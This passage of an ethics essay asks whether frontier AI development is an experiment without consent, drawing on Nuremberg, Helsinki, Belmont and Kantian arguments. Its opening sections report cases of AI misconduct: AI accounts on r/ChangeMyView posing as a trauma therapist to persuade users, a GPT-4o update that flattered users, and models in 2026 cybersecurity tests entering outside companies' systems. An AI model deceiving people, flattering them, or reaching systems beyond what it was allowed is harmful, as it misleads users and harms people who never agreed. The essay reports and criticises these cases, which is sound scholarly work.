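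University researchers ran the second study throughout. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. For some replies, the software first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. It wrote sixteen replies to each post, a language model chose the best one, and the account posted it after a random delay. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* reports the researchers' finding that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as humans did.

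Nobody on the forum knew about the study while it was running. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the paper never appeared in a journal, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' permission beforehand and a debriefing in which users could withdraw their data. She added that the study probably could not be called low-risk because the accounts posed as people such as a trauma therapist, although she might not have foreseen that they would.

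*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of the AI's comments that the moderators released. About 43% contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and about 65% appealed to personal experience that the software could not have had. Three quarters cited outside sources, and 93% contradicted the user in some way. Earlier studies of the forum had found that people there mostly make no claim to authority. The comparison is rough, since those studies covered other threads and a language model did most of the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed needed no ethics review for their own study because the posts came from machines.

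In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had tested well but made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that laboratory evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version in a split test liked it. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. It completed the release on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

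People tend to like flattery, so asking users whether they liked the new version was a poor way to detect the problem. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time. It promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, and to offer an optional trial phase to users who wanted to give feedback, which is a modest form of consent. But the users in the split test came closest to being human subjects, and they were few; most people who got the flattering model received it as an ordinary product update.

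In 2026, models from several developers reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, affecting organisations and people who had not agreed to take part. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's machines. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving outside systems in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, and CNN reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, affected a real software project and the person who maintained it.

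The companies whose systems the models entered were not human subjects, because the developers were studying their models and had not meant to involve anyone else. Yet these companies had a much stronger complaint than Facebook's users, who counted as research subjects but lost almost nothing on average. If the charge against frontier AI is mainly about imposed risk, the definition of a human subject excludes those with the strongest complaints.

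### Europe's consent rule for tests

The European Union has gone further than the United States by requiring some companies to get permission. Article 60 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets developers test certain high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. As adopted, it covers the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. The developer has to register the test and send a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within thirty days, the plan generally counts as approved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

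Under Article 61, each person must give informed consent before taking part. The developer must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that anyone may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. Police systems are exempt where asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data.

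The consent rule stops applying once the product goes on sale. Suppose a firm tests its recruitment software on real applicants in March and begins selling it in September. Applicants in March can refuse to take part, but applicants in October can't, even though the software is the same and may have no more information about them. Instead, the Act requires the developer to show that the system meets safety and quality requirements before selling it, and requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using such a system.

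The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which the Act scheduled for August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment would have extended Article 60 to AI inside regulated products without changing the consent rule. For now, a developer that wants to test recruitment software under Article 60 needs the applicants' consent, while one that simply sells it faces neither the consent rule nor the postponed duties.

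These rules do not cover most of what the critics call an experiment. A general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful, so OpenAI can run a split test or a staged release in Europe without following Article 61.

### Should a test face stricter rules than a launch?

Mollen thinks there is no good justification for requiring ethical approval for some studies, mostly at universities, but not for similar studies by companies or police forces. He argues that differences in risk, conditions or goals don't justify this. Unregulated studies can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of study take place in streets and on websites. Universities also work on commercial products, and companies also try to solve social problems.

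The remaining possibility is that academic scientists have special duties, because they spend public money or because science depends on public trust. Mollen replies that companies need trust too, and that they test on public roads and use other things taxpayers pay for. He admits that this part of his argument is inconclusive. He also concedes that there is little evidence that ethical regulation prevents abuse, which weakens the practical case for extending it.

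Mollen's argument about what he calls regulatory arbitrage is stronger. If only the university needs approval, the company in a joint project can collect the data and the university can analyse it. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of planning this, but their case shows that it works. However, treating companies and universities equally could also mean less protection for everyone. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Mollen quotes, has said that if companies need not worry about consent when they experiment on social media users, perhaps academics should be exempt too. Mollen prefers to raise the standard for companies, but he defers the full argument.

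*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues, reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on the doctors' badges, others that he put up posters, and others that he assigned patients at random to one or the other to see which saved more lives. People often judged the comparison inappropriate even though they did not object to either measure on its own. Participants with more education were just as likely to react this way.

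Letting that reaction guide the law can have perverse results, because a director can act on a guess without anyone's permission but faces complaints for testing whether it is right. Meyer and her colleagues therefore give some reason to doubt that public anger at a test shows that the test was wrong. But Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst treatment any participant received in it. On that view, people who object to an experiment mostly object to what it does to participants.

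Both findings matter less than they might seem to for the most serious version of the charge. Meyer's argument applies only when both options would be acceptable without a test. Posters and badges meet that condition. The Zurich team cannot use the argument, because nobody would have accepted a standing policy of filling a forum with fake trauma therapists. Critics who fear a catastrophe also consider releasing a frontier model unacceptable, tested or not. The argument does count against a rule that requires consent for tests but not for launches. OpenAI could have complied with such a rule in April 2025 by skipping the split test and releasing the flattering model to everyone.

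## What research ethics requires, from Nuremberg to today

Premise 3 of the charge, that an experiment on people is permissible only with their informed consent, comes from a series of codes and laws that began in 1947. These rules require much more than consent, and they sometimes allow research without it.

### The Nuremberg Code

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The case was *United States v. Brandt*, after Karl Brandt, a former personal physician to Hitler. In their judgment of August 1947, the judges accepted that some kinds of experiments on people are ethical within limits, and listed ten conditions for them, which the *British Medical Journal* reprinted as *The Nuremberg Code* (1996).

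Point 1 begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, and must be free to choose without force, fraud, deceit or duress. He must also know and understand enough to make an "enlightened decision". Before he agrees, the experimenter must tell him the nature, length, purpose and methods of the experiment, its reasonably foreseeable hazards, and its possible effects on his health. Everyone who starts, directs or helps run the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of this consent, and can't safely leave it to someone else. If the Code applied to a frontier AI company, that duty would fall on ordinary engineers as well as on the dozen people Bengio has in mind.

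Point 5 forbids any experiment that the experimenters have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where they also serve as subjects. This exception does not clearly cover AI developers, although they would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. The judges were unsure even about doctors who share the danger, and such doctors would still need the consent of their other subjects under point 1. Point 5 also concerns deaths that the experimenter expects, so it supports MIRI, which thinks that AI will very likely kill everyone, better than it supports Bengio, who calls the future uncertain. Bengio could rely on point 6, under which the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

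Under point 9 of the Nuremberg Code, the subject may end the experiment if his physical or mental state makes continuing seem impossible to him. This right is fairly narrow, since someone who has merely changed his mind may not qualify. Under point 10, the scientist in charge must be prepared to stop at any stage if he has good reason to think that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. He can do this only while he controls the experiment, and an AI developer gives up that control when it lets others download a model.

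### What later rules changed

The Code fitted doctors who experimented on prisoners better than doctors who tried new treatments on their own patients. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) separated research that might help the patient from research with a purely scientific aim. For purely scientific research, the doctor had to explain the risks and obtain free consent, normally in writing. But a doctor who combined research with treatment needed consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology", so he could presumably say nothing if he thought the truth would upset the patient too much.

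The World Medical Association also let guardians consent for legally incompetent people. Read literally, the Nuremberg Code would have ruled out research on young children and people with severe dementia, because it required the subject himself to have legal capacity. In other ways the Association was stricter than the Code. In purely scientific research, a subject could withdraw permission at any time, whatever his physical or mental state, and the researcher remained responsible for the research even after the subject consented. The Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) said an independent doctor should obtain consent from a patient who depended on the investigator, because she might find it hard to refuse the person treating her.

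The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration several times since 1964. The latest revision, adopted in October 2024, took 30 months, according to the Association's announcement, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) uses "participants" where the 1964 text used "subjects". It also covers research on identifiable human material or data, so a person can have a claim against researchers who only see her records. But the Declaration is still a statement of principles for medical research, and in 1964 the Association told doctors it was "only a guide".

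Consent to experiments also became part of international law. The UN General Assembly adopted the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in 1966, and it came into force in 1976. Article 7 bans torture and cruel treatment, and adds that no one may be subjected "without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". According to the encyclopedia entry *Article Seven, International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the delegates who debated the wording in the 1950s wanted to outlaw what the Nazi doctors had done without hindering legitimate research. They kept free consent as an important test of when an experiment becomes cruel or degrading treatment. They also removed a phrase about experiments "involving risk" that a person's health did not require. In their view, "experimentation" already excluded treatment a patient needs.

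The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, read this article strictly in *CCPR General Comment No. 20* (1992). It said that states must protect people against private individuals as well as officials. It allowed no exceptions, even in a public emergency, and no extenuating circumstances.

Article 7 best fits the charge against AI companies. It mentions science as well as medicine, and on the committee's reading it rules out the defence that a more careless rival would otherwise run the experiment. But critics who rely on it must still show that AI companies are subjecting people to "scientific experimentation" as the delegates meant it, and they were thinking of concentration camps. This would be easier to show for a secret study of chatbot users than for the release of a chatbot. The article also gets little attention in practice. The committee complained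 that governments' reports generally contained little information about experiments.

### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

A scandal at home did much to shape the American rules. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred poor black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers misled the men about the study. They also withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, because treating the men would have interrupted the study.

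In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. *The Belmont Report*, which the commission published in 1979, set out three. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who can't. The commission derived the need for informed consent from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible, which requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, so researchers have to choose their subjects fairly.

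The commission thought that Tuskegee was unjust as well as harmful. Syphilis was not confined to poor black men in the rural South, but they were the ones the researchers used. In its view, research is unfair if researchers choose people because they are easy to find or manipulate. Taylor objects partly on these grounds to firms that test payment systems in refugee camps. Even if the refugees had agreed, one could fairly ask why the firms were not testing on their own customers at home.

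The commission also held that a procedure is not research merely because it is experimental, as when a surgeon tries a new technique on one patient. But it wanted radically new procedures to undergo formal research early, so that doctors could find out whether they were safe and effective. The same reasoning supports a duty on AI developers to study a radically new product.

### What the Common Rule requires

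The Common Rule turns the commission's idea of consent into a list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), researchers normally have to tell each subject:

- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen, and which procedures are experimental
- what risks and discomforts they can reasonably foresee
- what benefits the subject or others can reasonably expect
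- what other treatments might suit the subject better
- how far they will keep her records confidential
- whether she can get compensation or treatment if the study injures her (when the risk is more than minimal)
- whom to contact with questions or about an injury
- that she may refuse or leave at any time without losing anything she is entitled to
- whether anyone may use her data or samples in later research, if the study collects identifiable ones.

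Where appropriate, researchers must also warn a participant that the study may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to tell her about new findings that might change her mind about taking part. The consent form has to begin with the information most likely to help her decide, in language she can understand. It may not contain language that waives her legal rights or releases the researchers from liability for negligence.

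Clicking "accept" on a website falls well short of this, not least because many terms of service limit the company's liability.

### The parts of valid consent

Valid consent requires more than a signed form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the term is short for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone able to decide. The person must also understand the information they are given, and must actively give permission, which they can later withdraw. Any of these six parts can be missing when the others are present. Suppose a hospital is comparing a new drug for high blood pressure with a placebo, and a doctor invites Ruth, one of her patients, to take part.

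**Competence** is the ability to understand a choice and make it. If the doctor asks while Ruth is delirious with a fever, her "yes" does not count, however clearly the doctor explains the trial. The doctor could wait until Ruth recovers. If she will never recover, someone else may have to decide for her. The Belmont commission thought that researchers should still respect an incapable person's objection, unless the study offers a treatment the person can't get elsewhere.

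**Disclosure** means that the researcher gives the subject the information she needs. It fails if the researcher leaves out that the drug has damaged some patients' livers. The commission thought that researchers should say more than doctors usually tell their patients, because research happens "precisely when a common understanding does not exist". It suggested asking what a reasonable volunteer would want to know, given that she does not need the procedure for her own care. This standard is demanding for frontier AI because even the developers understand so little about it.

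**Understanding** fails if Ruth hears that half the patients will get a placebo but still believes her own doctor will make sure she gets the drug. Philosophers disagree about whether she must actually understand. Some think a fair chance to understand is enough if she could easily have understood but didn't bother to listen. The commission expected researchers to check that subjects had understood, and to take more care when the risks were serious.

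**Voluntariness** fails if the doctor hints that patients who refuse may lose their place at the clinic. The commission called an open threat of this kind coercion. It also warned of undue influence, meaning an excessive or improper reward, such as an enormous payment to a patient who is about to lose her home. The families in Taylor's example, who received rent-free housing for living inside a marketing experiment, may have been unduly influenced, depending on what other housing they could afford.

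**Authorisation** means giving permission for something specific. If Ruth agrees to a blood test and the doctor enrols her in a drug trial, she has not authorised the trial, even if she knows all about it and has no objection. The charge depends heavily on authorisation. Someone who reads a lot about the dangers of AI and carries on with his life may be competent, well informed and under no pressure, but he has not given anyone permission to expose him to those dangers.

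**The right to withdraw** lets a subject take back her consent. Ruth may have given valid consent in March, but if the drug makes her dizzy in April and the staff tell her she must finish the course, her consent no longer covers the treatment.

A refusal does not have to meet the same standard as consent. Suppose a competent patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his decision is uninformed, but surgeons still may not operate against his will. This supports people who reject the risks of AI after watching a campaign film, because their poor understanding of the subject does not turn their refusal into permission. But the rule protects a patient's control over his own body, and it normally does not apply when refusal would seriously endanger others. Refusing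 a project that affects everyone is different, because stopping it would also deprive people who want its benefits.

### Why a willing subject is not enough

Eight of the ten points in *The Nuremberg Code* (all but 1 and 9) leave nothing for the subject to decide, so they bind the experimenter even if every subject is eager to take part. For example, the experiment must promise useful results that nobody could get another way, build on animal experiments and existing knowledge, and be run by qualified scientists with proper facilities.

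Review boards apply the same idea today. Under the Common Rule, a board may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Suppose a healthy man offers to take a drug that will probably destroy his kidneys so that a researcher can confirm what earlier studies have already shown. The board should refuse even if he is competent, fully informed and sincere.

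Emanuel, Wendler and Grady argue in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000) that consent is never sufficient for ethical clinical research. They complain of a "near obsession with autonomy" in American bioethics and list consent as one of seven requirements. Researchers must also pursue questions of social or scientific value, use sound methods, choose subjects fairly, keep the risks in proportion to the benefits and submit the study to independent review. After people enrol, researchers must continue to respect them, for instance by protecting their privacy and telling them about newly discovered risks.

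It is less clear how much weight a volunteer's willingness should have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, most theorists assume that consent alone does not determine when researchers may expose some people to risk for the benefit of others. They disagree about where the limit lies, and some think no risk is too high in itself if the benefit to others is great enough. The Belmont commission wanted review boards to demand especially strong justification when a study might cause serious impairment, but added that in rare cases a subject's obvious willingness could help justify the risk.

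Research ethics also requires that a study's benefits justify its risks, which the slogan about AI as an experiment without consent leaves out. A training run that had a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth, and whose only benefit was a slightly better image generator, would be indefensible even if everyone had signed a consent form. A review board that took the risk seriously would reject it.

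MIRI therefore hardly needs premise 3. If frontier AI will very likely kill everyone, developing it violates the limits on risk, whether or not people consent. Bengio's proposals also fit these parts of research ethics better than they fit the consent rule, since he asks for something close to independent review and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

### When research can go ahead without consent

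Premise 3 is also too strong as a description of medical ethics, because consent is not always necessary. Emanuel and colleagues think clinical research needs it in most cases but not all. A baby can't consent, and her parents' permission, though important, is not her consent. Review boards can also waive consent for some low-risk studies, such as research on old medical records where finding every patient would be impractical.

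Low risk alone may not make consent unnecessary. *Consent in Clinical Research* (O'Neil 2018) argues that the main consideration is whether doing the study without consent would infringe the subjects' rights. A researcher who counts how many visitors take the hospital stairs infringes nobody's rights. If she pricks a sleeping patient's finger for a drop of blood, the risk is tiny, but the patient can reasonably object that she did this to his body without his permission.

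On this view, AI companies would need consent for some harmless things, such as reading a user's private conversations for a study. If they expose people to catastrophic risk without consent, they would need a justification other than the medical exceptions. Those exceptions mostly cover people who can't decide for themselves and studies that pose very little danger. A danger of mass death is far from minimal, and most of the people who face it can decide for themselves.

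Van de Poel uses the claim that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to support his own approach to new technology. He asks what respect for autonomy, the principle behind the consent rule, requires when a technology affects a whole society, rather than applying the rule directly. This step is reasonable but needs care, because permission for doctors to study an unconscious patient without her consent does not show that a company may do as it likes with conscious people.

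### Rules for people a researcher can name

These codes were mostly written for studies in which a researcher could ask a particular person for consent. The Nuremberg judges gave each experimenter a personal duty to check the subject's consent. In the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, "the doctor" explains the research to "the subject". Under the Common Rule, the consent form must list a contact for the subject in case something goes wrong. The rule covers only living people, so it leaves out those not yet born, although they would lose the most if a catastrophe ended humanity.

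In medical research, the risks usually fall on separate individuals, and doctors tend to know at least what kinds of harm are possible. Van de Poel points out that the risks of some technologies also fall on individuals. The risk from nanoparticles in sunscreen, for example, falls largely on the wearer. But a chemical plant explosion endangers everyone nearby at once, and it may be hard even to list the people at risk.

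Frontier AI poses some risks to identifiable users and others to everyone. A company testing whether a flattering chatbot makes people dependent can identify the users in its study, tell them about the risk and let them leave, so the existing rules would need little change to cover it. The rules offer much less guidance on loss of control of an AI system, because no developer could list everyone at risk and no individual could withdraw from the danger.

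A defender of the AI companies may conclude that consent does not apply to such risks. A critic may reply that the rules do not address them because no medical researcher had ever been in a position to endanger everyone. The rules cannot settle this disagreement. The Belmont commission came close to the question in 1979, in a footnote on "social experimentation", a term it did not define. It said that the problems of such research might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, declined to make any policy, and left the matter to a successor.

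## Why experiments need consent, and how Kantian the reason is

The research codes do not mention frontier AI, so whether their consent rule extends to it depends on why experimenters have to ask for consent. Similarly, a hospital that bans phones near its monitors because the signals interfere with the equipment should ban tablets too, but it has no reason to ban paper notebooks. Philosophers have given several reasons for requiring consent, some of which cover only the people a researcher studies.

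### From Kant's formula to the consent form

The usual answer goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. That is, other people have purposes of their own, and nobody may treat them as just a tool. Because of the word "merely", the rule doesn't forbid every use of other people. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver took the job for his own reasons and can leave it. By contrast, a doctor who infects a prisoner to see how the disease develops gives no weight to the prisoner's purposes.

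In 1977 the philosopher Alan Donagan derived the duty to obtain informed consent from this idea. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that every human being has a unique dignity and is therefore an end in every relation with others, so nobody may interfere with a person who is pursuing happiness "in whatever way seems best to him". An experiment interferes with its subjects unless they have chosen to take part, so the researcher needs their consent.

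The step about interference is the doubtful one. Taken literally, it would rule out speed limits, which interfere with people who are happiest driving fast. Donagan presumably meant interference with choices that are a person's own to make, the clearest example being what happens to his body. It is much less clear that each person has a separate right to decide whether a company may build a more capable AI model, because the developers and their customers are pursuing happiness too.

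Kant's formula also leads to possible consent, rather than the actual consent recorded on a consent form. A person gives actual consent at a particular time, for example by signing her name or saying yes. Possible consent means only that she could agree, whether or not she ever does. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender cannot possibly agree to this, because if he knew the truth he would no longer be making a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant linked respect for persons to what they could possibly or rationally consent to, not to what they have actually consented to.

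A person can give either kind of consent without the other. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion could perhaps rationally accept it, since it would save his life, but the doctors have to respect his refusal. Another patient agrees to join a trial whose real purpose the researchers have hidden, but he could not have agreed to a scheme that worked only as long as he didn't know about it.

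The research codes require actual consent, so they do not follow directly from Kant. They also rule out justifying a global project on the grounds that its benefits are large enough that everyone could rationally agree to it. If a drug company forgot to ask its subjects for consent, a review board would not accept the defense that they could have agreed.

Kant's test of possible consent still supports some of AI's critics, though it counts more clearly against hidden testing than against imposed risk. The forum users in the Zurich study could not have agreed to let a fake trauma therapist deceive them, because knowing about the deception would have ended it. But a person can knowingly accept a danger that companies announce publicly, provided it is small enough for a reasonable person to accept.

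### Consent as a waiver

Bioethicists usually connect Kant with consent forms through the idea of autonomy, or self-government. Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that this connection fails. Consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as bold and independent ones, so she concludes that their purpose can't be to secure autonomy. She also says that most modern accounts have reduced autonomy to some form of individual independence and have moved away from Kant's view. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the modern notion to John Stuart Mill instead. Mill held that each person is sovereign over his own body and mind, largely because he thought people's lives go better that way.

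O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. This makes the consent rule indirectly Kantian, since deception and coercion are the standard examples of treatment that nobody could agree to. She would therefore rather let people ask for as much information as they want, and change their minds while they still can, than rely on a long form with many boxes, though such a form may protect the hospital from lawsuits.

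*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* (2007) accepts O'Neill's criticism but rejects her Kantian replacement, arguing that it cannot explain why coercion is wrong. It recommends returning to respect for persons as ends in themselves, together with the liberal idea that certain kinds of decision belong to the individual. A critic of AI who took this view would still have to show that whether to be exposed to AI risk is that kind of decision.

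O'Neill points out two limits of consent that affect the charge. Individual consent is no use for choosing public health policies, because a city can't adjust the purity of its water to suit each resident. Agreeing to one thing also doesn't mean agreeing to another, even when the two are closely connected. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue and were horrified to learn that staff had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but the parents had not agreed to the removal of organs. Similarly, someone who accepts a chatbot's terms has not agreed to the training of the next model, even if her subscription helps to pay for it.

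O'Neill developed her account further with Neil Manson in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They argue that people use consent to waive particular obligations, prohibitions and rights in controlled and specific ways. Cutting someone open is normally an assault. A patient's consent waives that prohibition for one surgeon and one operation, and leaves it in force against everyone else. An action that nothing prohibits doesn't need consent, because there is nothing to waive. A woman who wants to paint her kitchen yellow doesn't need her neighbour's consent, even if he hates the colour.

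In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) put the same idea in terms of rights. They hold that a person gives valid consent to an action exactly when she waives her right against it by saying or doing something. They imagine a patient who agrees to let his doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she is an artist who wants to sketch it. His agreement doesn't waive his right not to have a needle put in his arm.

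On this account, someone who objects that a company acted without her consent must also show that the company had a duty to her not to act that way. The charge against AI therefore also needs the premise that each person has a right not to be exposed to the risk.

People plausibly have some right not to be put at risk without their consent. If a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger at a sleeping stranger, he wrongs her even if the chamber is empty. But the right can't cover every risk, because a driver who passes a pedestrian slightly raises her chance of dying, and nobody thinks he needs her consent. Critics need to say whether frontier AI is more like the revolver or the car. If it will very likely kill everyone, as MIRI believes, it is worse than the revolver. If the danger is as uncertain as Bengio says, the comparison is harder and depends partly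 on who benefits and whether anyone has tried to reduce the risk.

A critic who has established this right does not need to call AI development an experiment, because developers would breach the right by imposing the risk even if they learned nothing from it. Nor does calling it an experiment give people the right if they lack it. Users in a hidden test are in a better position, since they can appeal to familiar rights against deception and the misuse of private conversations.

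### Self-rule, protection and trust

Autonomy became the standard justification for consent in the 1970s, and Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp were among those who did most to establish it. They called valid consent "autonomous authorization". According to *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, the underlying idea is that people should direct their own lives. Each person has rights against interference with her body and property, and when she consents, she waives them for a specific purpose.

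The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties for this view. If a surgeon tries out an experimental procedure on a patient who is under anaesthetic for something else, the surgeon grossly violates consent. But the patient was not doing or deciding anything at the time, so it is hard to say which of his actions the surgeon obstructed. A patient may also autonomously want the next available kidney but have no right to it, because other people are ahead of her on the list. Self-rule therefore seems to presuppose an account of which decisions belong to whom, just as the waiver account presupposes a list of rights.

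The same difficulty arises with AI. A translator who loses her work to a language model loses much of her control over her life, but she could have lost it to a cheaper translator without anyone owing her a say. An AI catastrophe is different because it would end everyone's plans at once. But a man with a disease that AI might cure can say that stopping AI development threatens his plans too.

A simpler reason for requiring consent is that it protects people from harm. Patients usually know their own interests better than their doctors do, and care about them more. On this view, consent matters only where it protects someone. In research on anonymous health records, the main danger is a data breach, which few patients can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such studies may need legal and technical safeguards, and a democratic decision about any remaining risk, more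 than they need consent forms. Catastrophic AI risk is similar, because few members of the public could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and their consent would not make the model safer. Concern for bystanders' safety is therefore a better argument for the independent evaluators Bengio wants than for individual consent.

Consent can also prevent exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone, as the Tuskegee researchers did. A chatbot company might exploit a lonely user if it studied her dependence on the product in order to deepen it. Bystanders are harder to fit in, because the company gains nothing from their being in danger. (It may have trained its model on things they wrote, but that is a complaint about their writing.)

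This leads to a dispute about Kant's formula. A drug researcher can't run a trial without subjects, but an AI developer doesn't need bystanders to be at risk and would prefer them to be safe. Some philosophers conclude that endangering people as a side effect does not use them, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Others reply that Kant also tells people to treat one another as ends, and that someone who accepts a stranger's death as a side effect of his project fails to do so, whether or not he needs the stranger. The dispute is unresolved, and whether the Kantian version of the charge holds for people who never use AI depends on it.

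Another reason to require consent is public trust. If doctors experimented on patients in secret, sick people might stay away from hospitals. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that, on this view, giving a patient a drug without her consent would be less wrong if the drug left no trace in her blood. Another objection is that the doctor wrongs the patient herself, and not only the people who will trust doctors less. More trust also may not be a good thing in the case of AI, because a trusting public would be in greater danger if MIRI is right about the companies.

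The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that consent protects people from another person's arbitrary control, a reason bioethicists rarely discuss. Researchers know far more than their subjects, and the right to refuse or leave gives the subjects some power. Of the reasons for consent, this one is closest to the complaint that a few billionaires are deciding humanity's future. Its weakness is that it doesn't fully explain consent in medicine, where doctors have to ask their patients even when others supervise them closely. For AI policy that weakness is almost an advantage, because laws and inspectors could limit the companies' power over the public without asking each person for consent.

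The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a more personal reason for requiring consent. If his architect builds him a house he dislikes, he can move, but he can't move out of his body. A body belongs to one person, so it makes sense to give her the last word about it. Critics of AI might make the same argument about the planet, which they can't leave either, but the eight billion people who share it can't all have the last word about it.

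### Jonas on progress

In 1968 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a lecture on experiments with human subjects, and he published it the following year. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher had described 22 studies in which researchers put people at risk without properly informing them. Many doctors nevertheless thought society had a right to demand research.

Jonas disagreed with the usual view that experiments are troubling mainly because they use a person as a means. Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing* recounts his argument that people are used as means in all kinds of social settings, whereas an experiment turns the person into "a passive thing merely to be acted on", a sample that stands for others like it. A conscripted soldier is also used as a means, but he still acts.

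Jonas argued that research subjects must make the purpose of the research their own, as well as give permission. He therefore thought researchers should look for volunteers first among the people who best understand and share that purpose, starting with themselves, and turn last to those who are ill, poor or confined. He knew this would slow medicine down and thought the delay was justified.

As Leon Kass, chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, summarised it at the council's *Sixth Meeting* (2002), Jonas's argument depends on the difference between averting a disaster and promoting a good, and most medical research is closer to promoting a good. Jonas called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". He thought future generations have a right to "an unplundered planet" but not to miracle cures.

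Janet Rowley, a cancer researcher on the President's Council on Bioethics, thought Jonas had overlooked desperate patients. Some of her colleagues' patients had tried every standard treatment and were eager to join experiments. Doctors can now cure many children with leukaemia because earlier patients took part in them. Another member replied that Jonas did not consider it an experiment on a patient if doctors tried a new therapy after the established ones had failed.

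In *Beyond voluntary consent* (1993), Fethe defends Jonas's claim that people have no duty to volunteer except in widespread medical emergencies. But he argues that preferring committed volunteers adds little to ordinary informed consent and may weaken it. A scientist who has spent ten years on a project, for instance, may underrate its dangers or find it awkward to refuse in front of her colleagues.

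Jonas's complaint that experiments turn people into samples applies to users in a split test, who matter to the company at that moment as data points. Even when such a test does not need consent, the company could at least tell users about it. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* argues that notifying people is itself a way to respect them, and reports that many want to know when they are in a study. Jonas's complaint does not apply to bystanders, because nobody is sampling them. They have a better argument in the right to an unplundered planet, which a permanent loss of human control would surely violate.

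### The defence that developers share the risk

AI developers can point out that a catastrophe would kill them too. The Nuremberg judges were unsure whether sharing the danger could excuse researchers who ran a deadly experiment. Jonas may seem to support the developers' defense, because he wanted researchers to be the first to volunteer as subjects.

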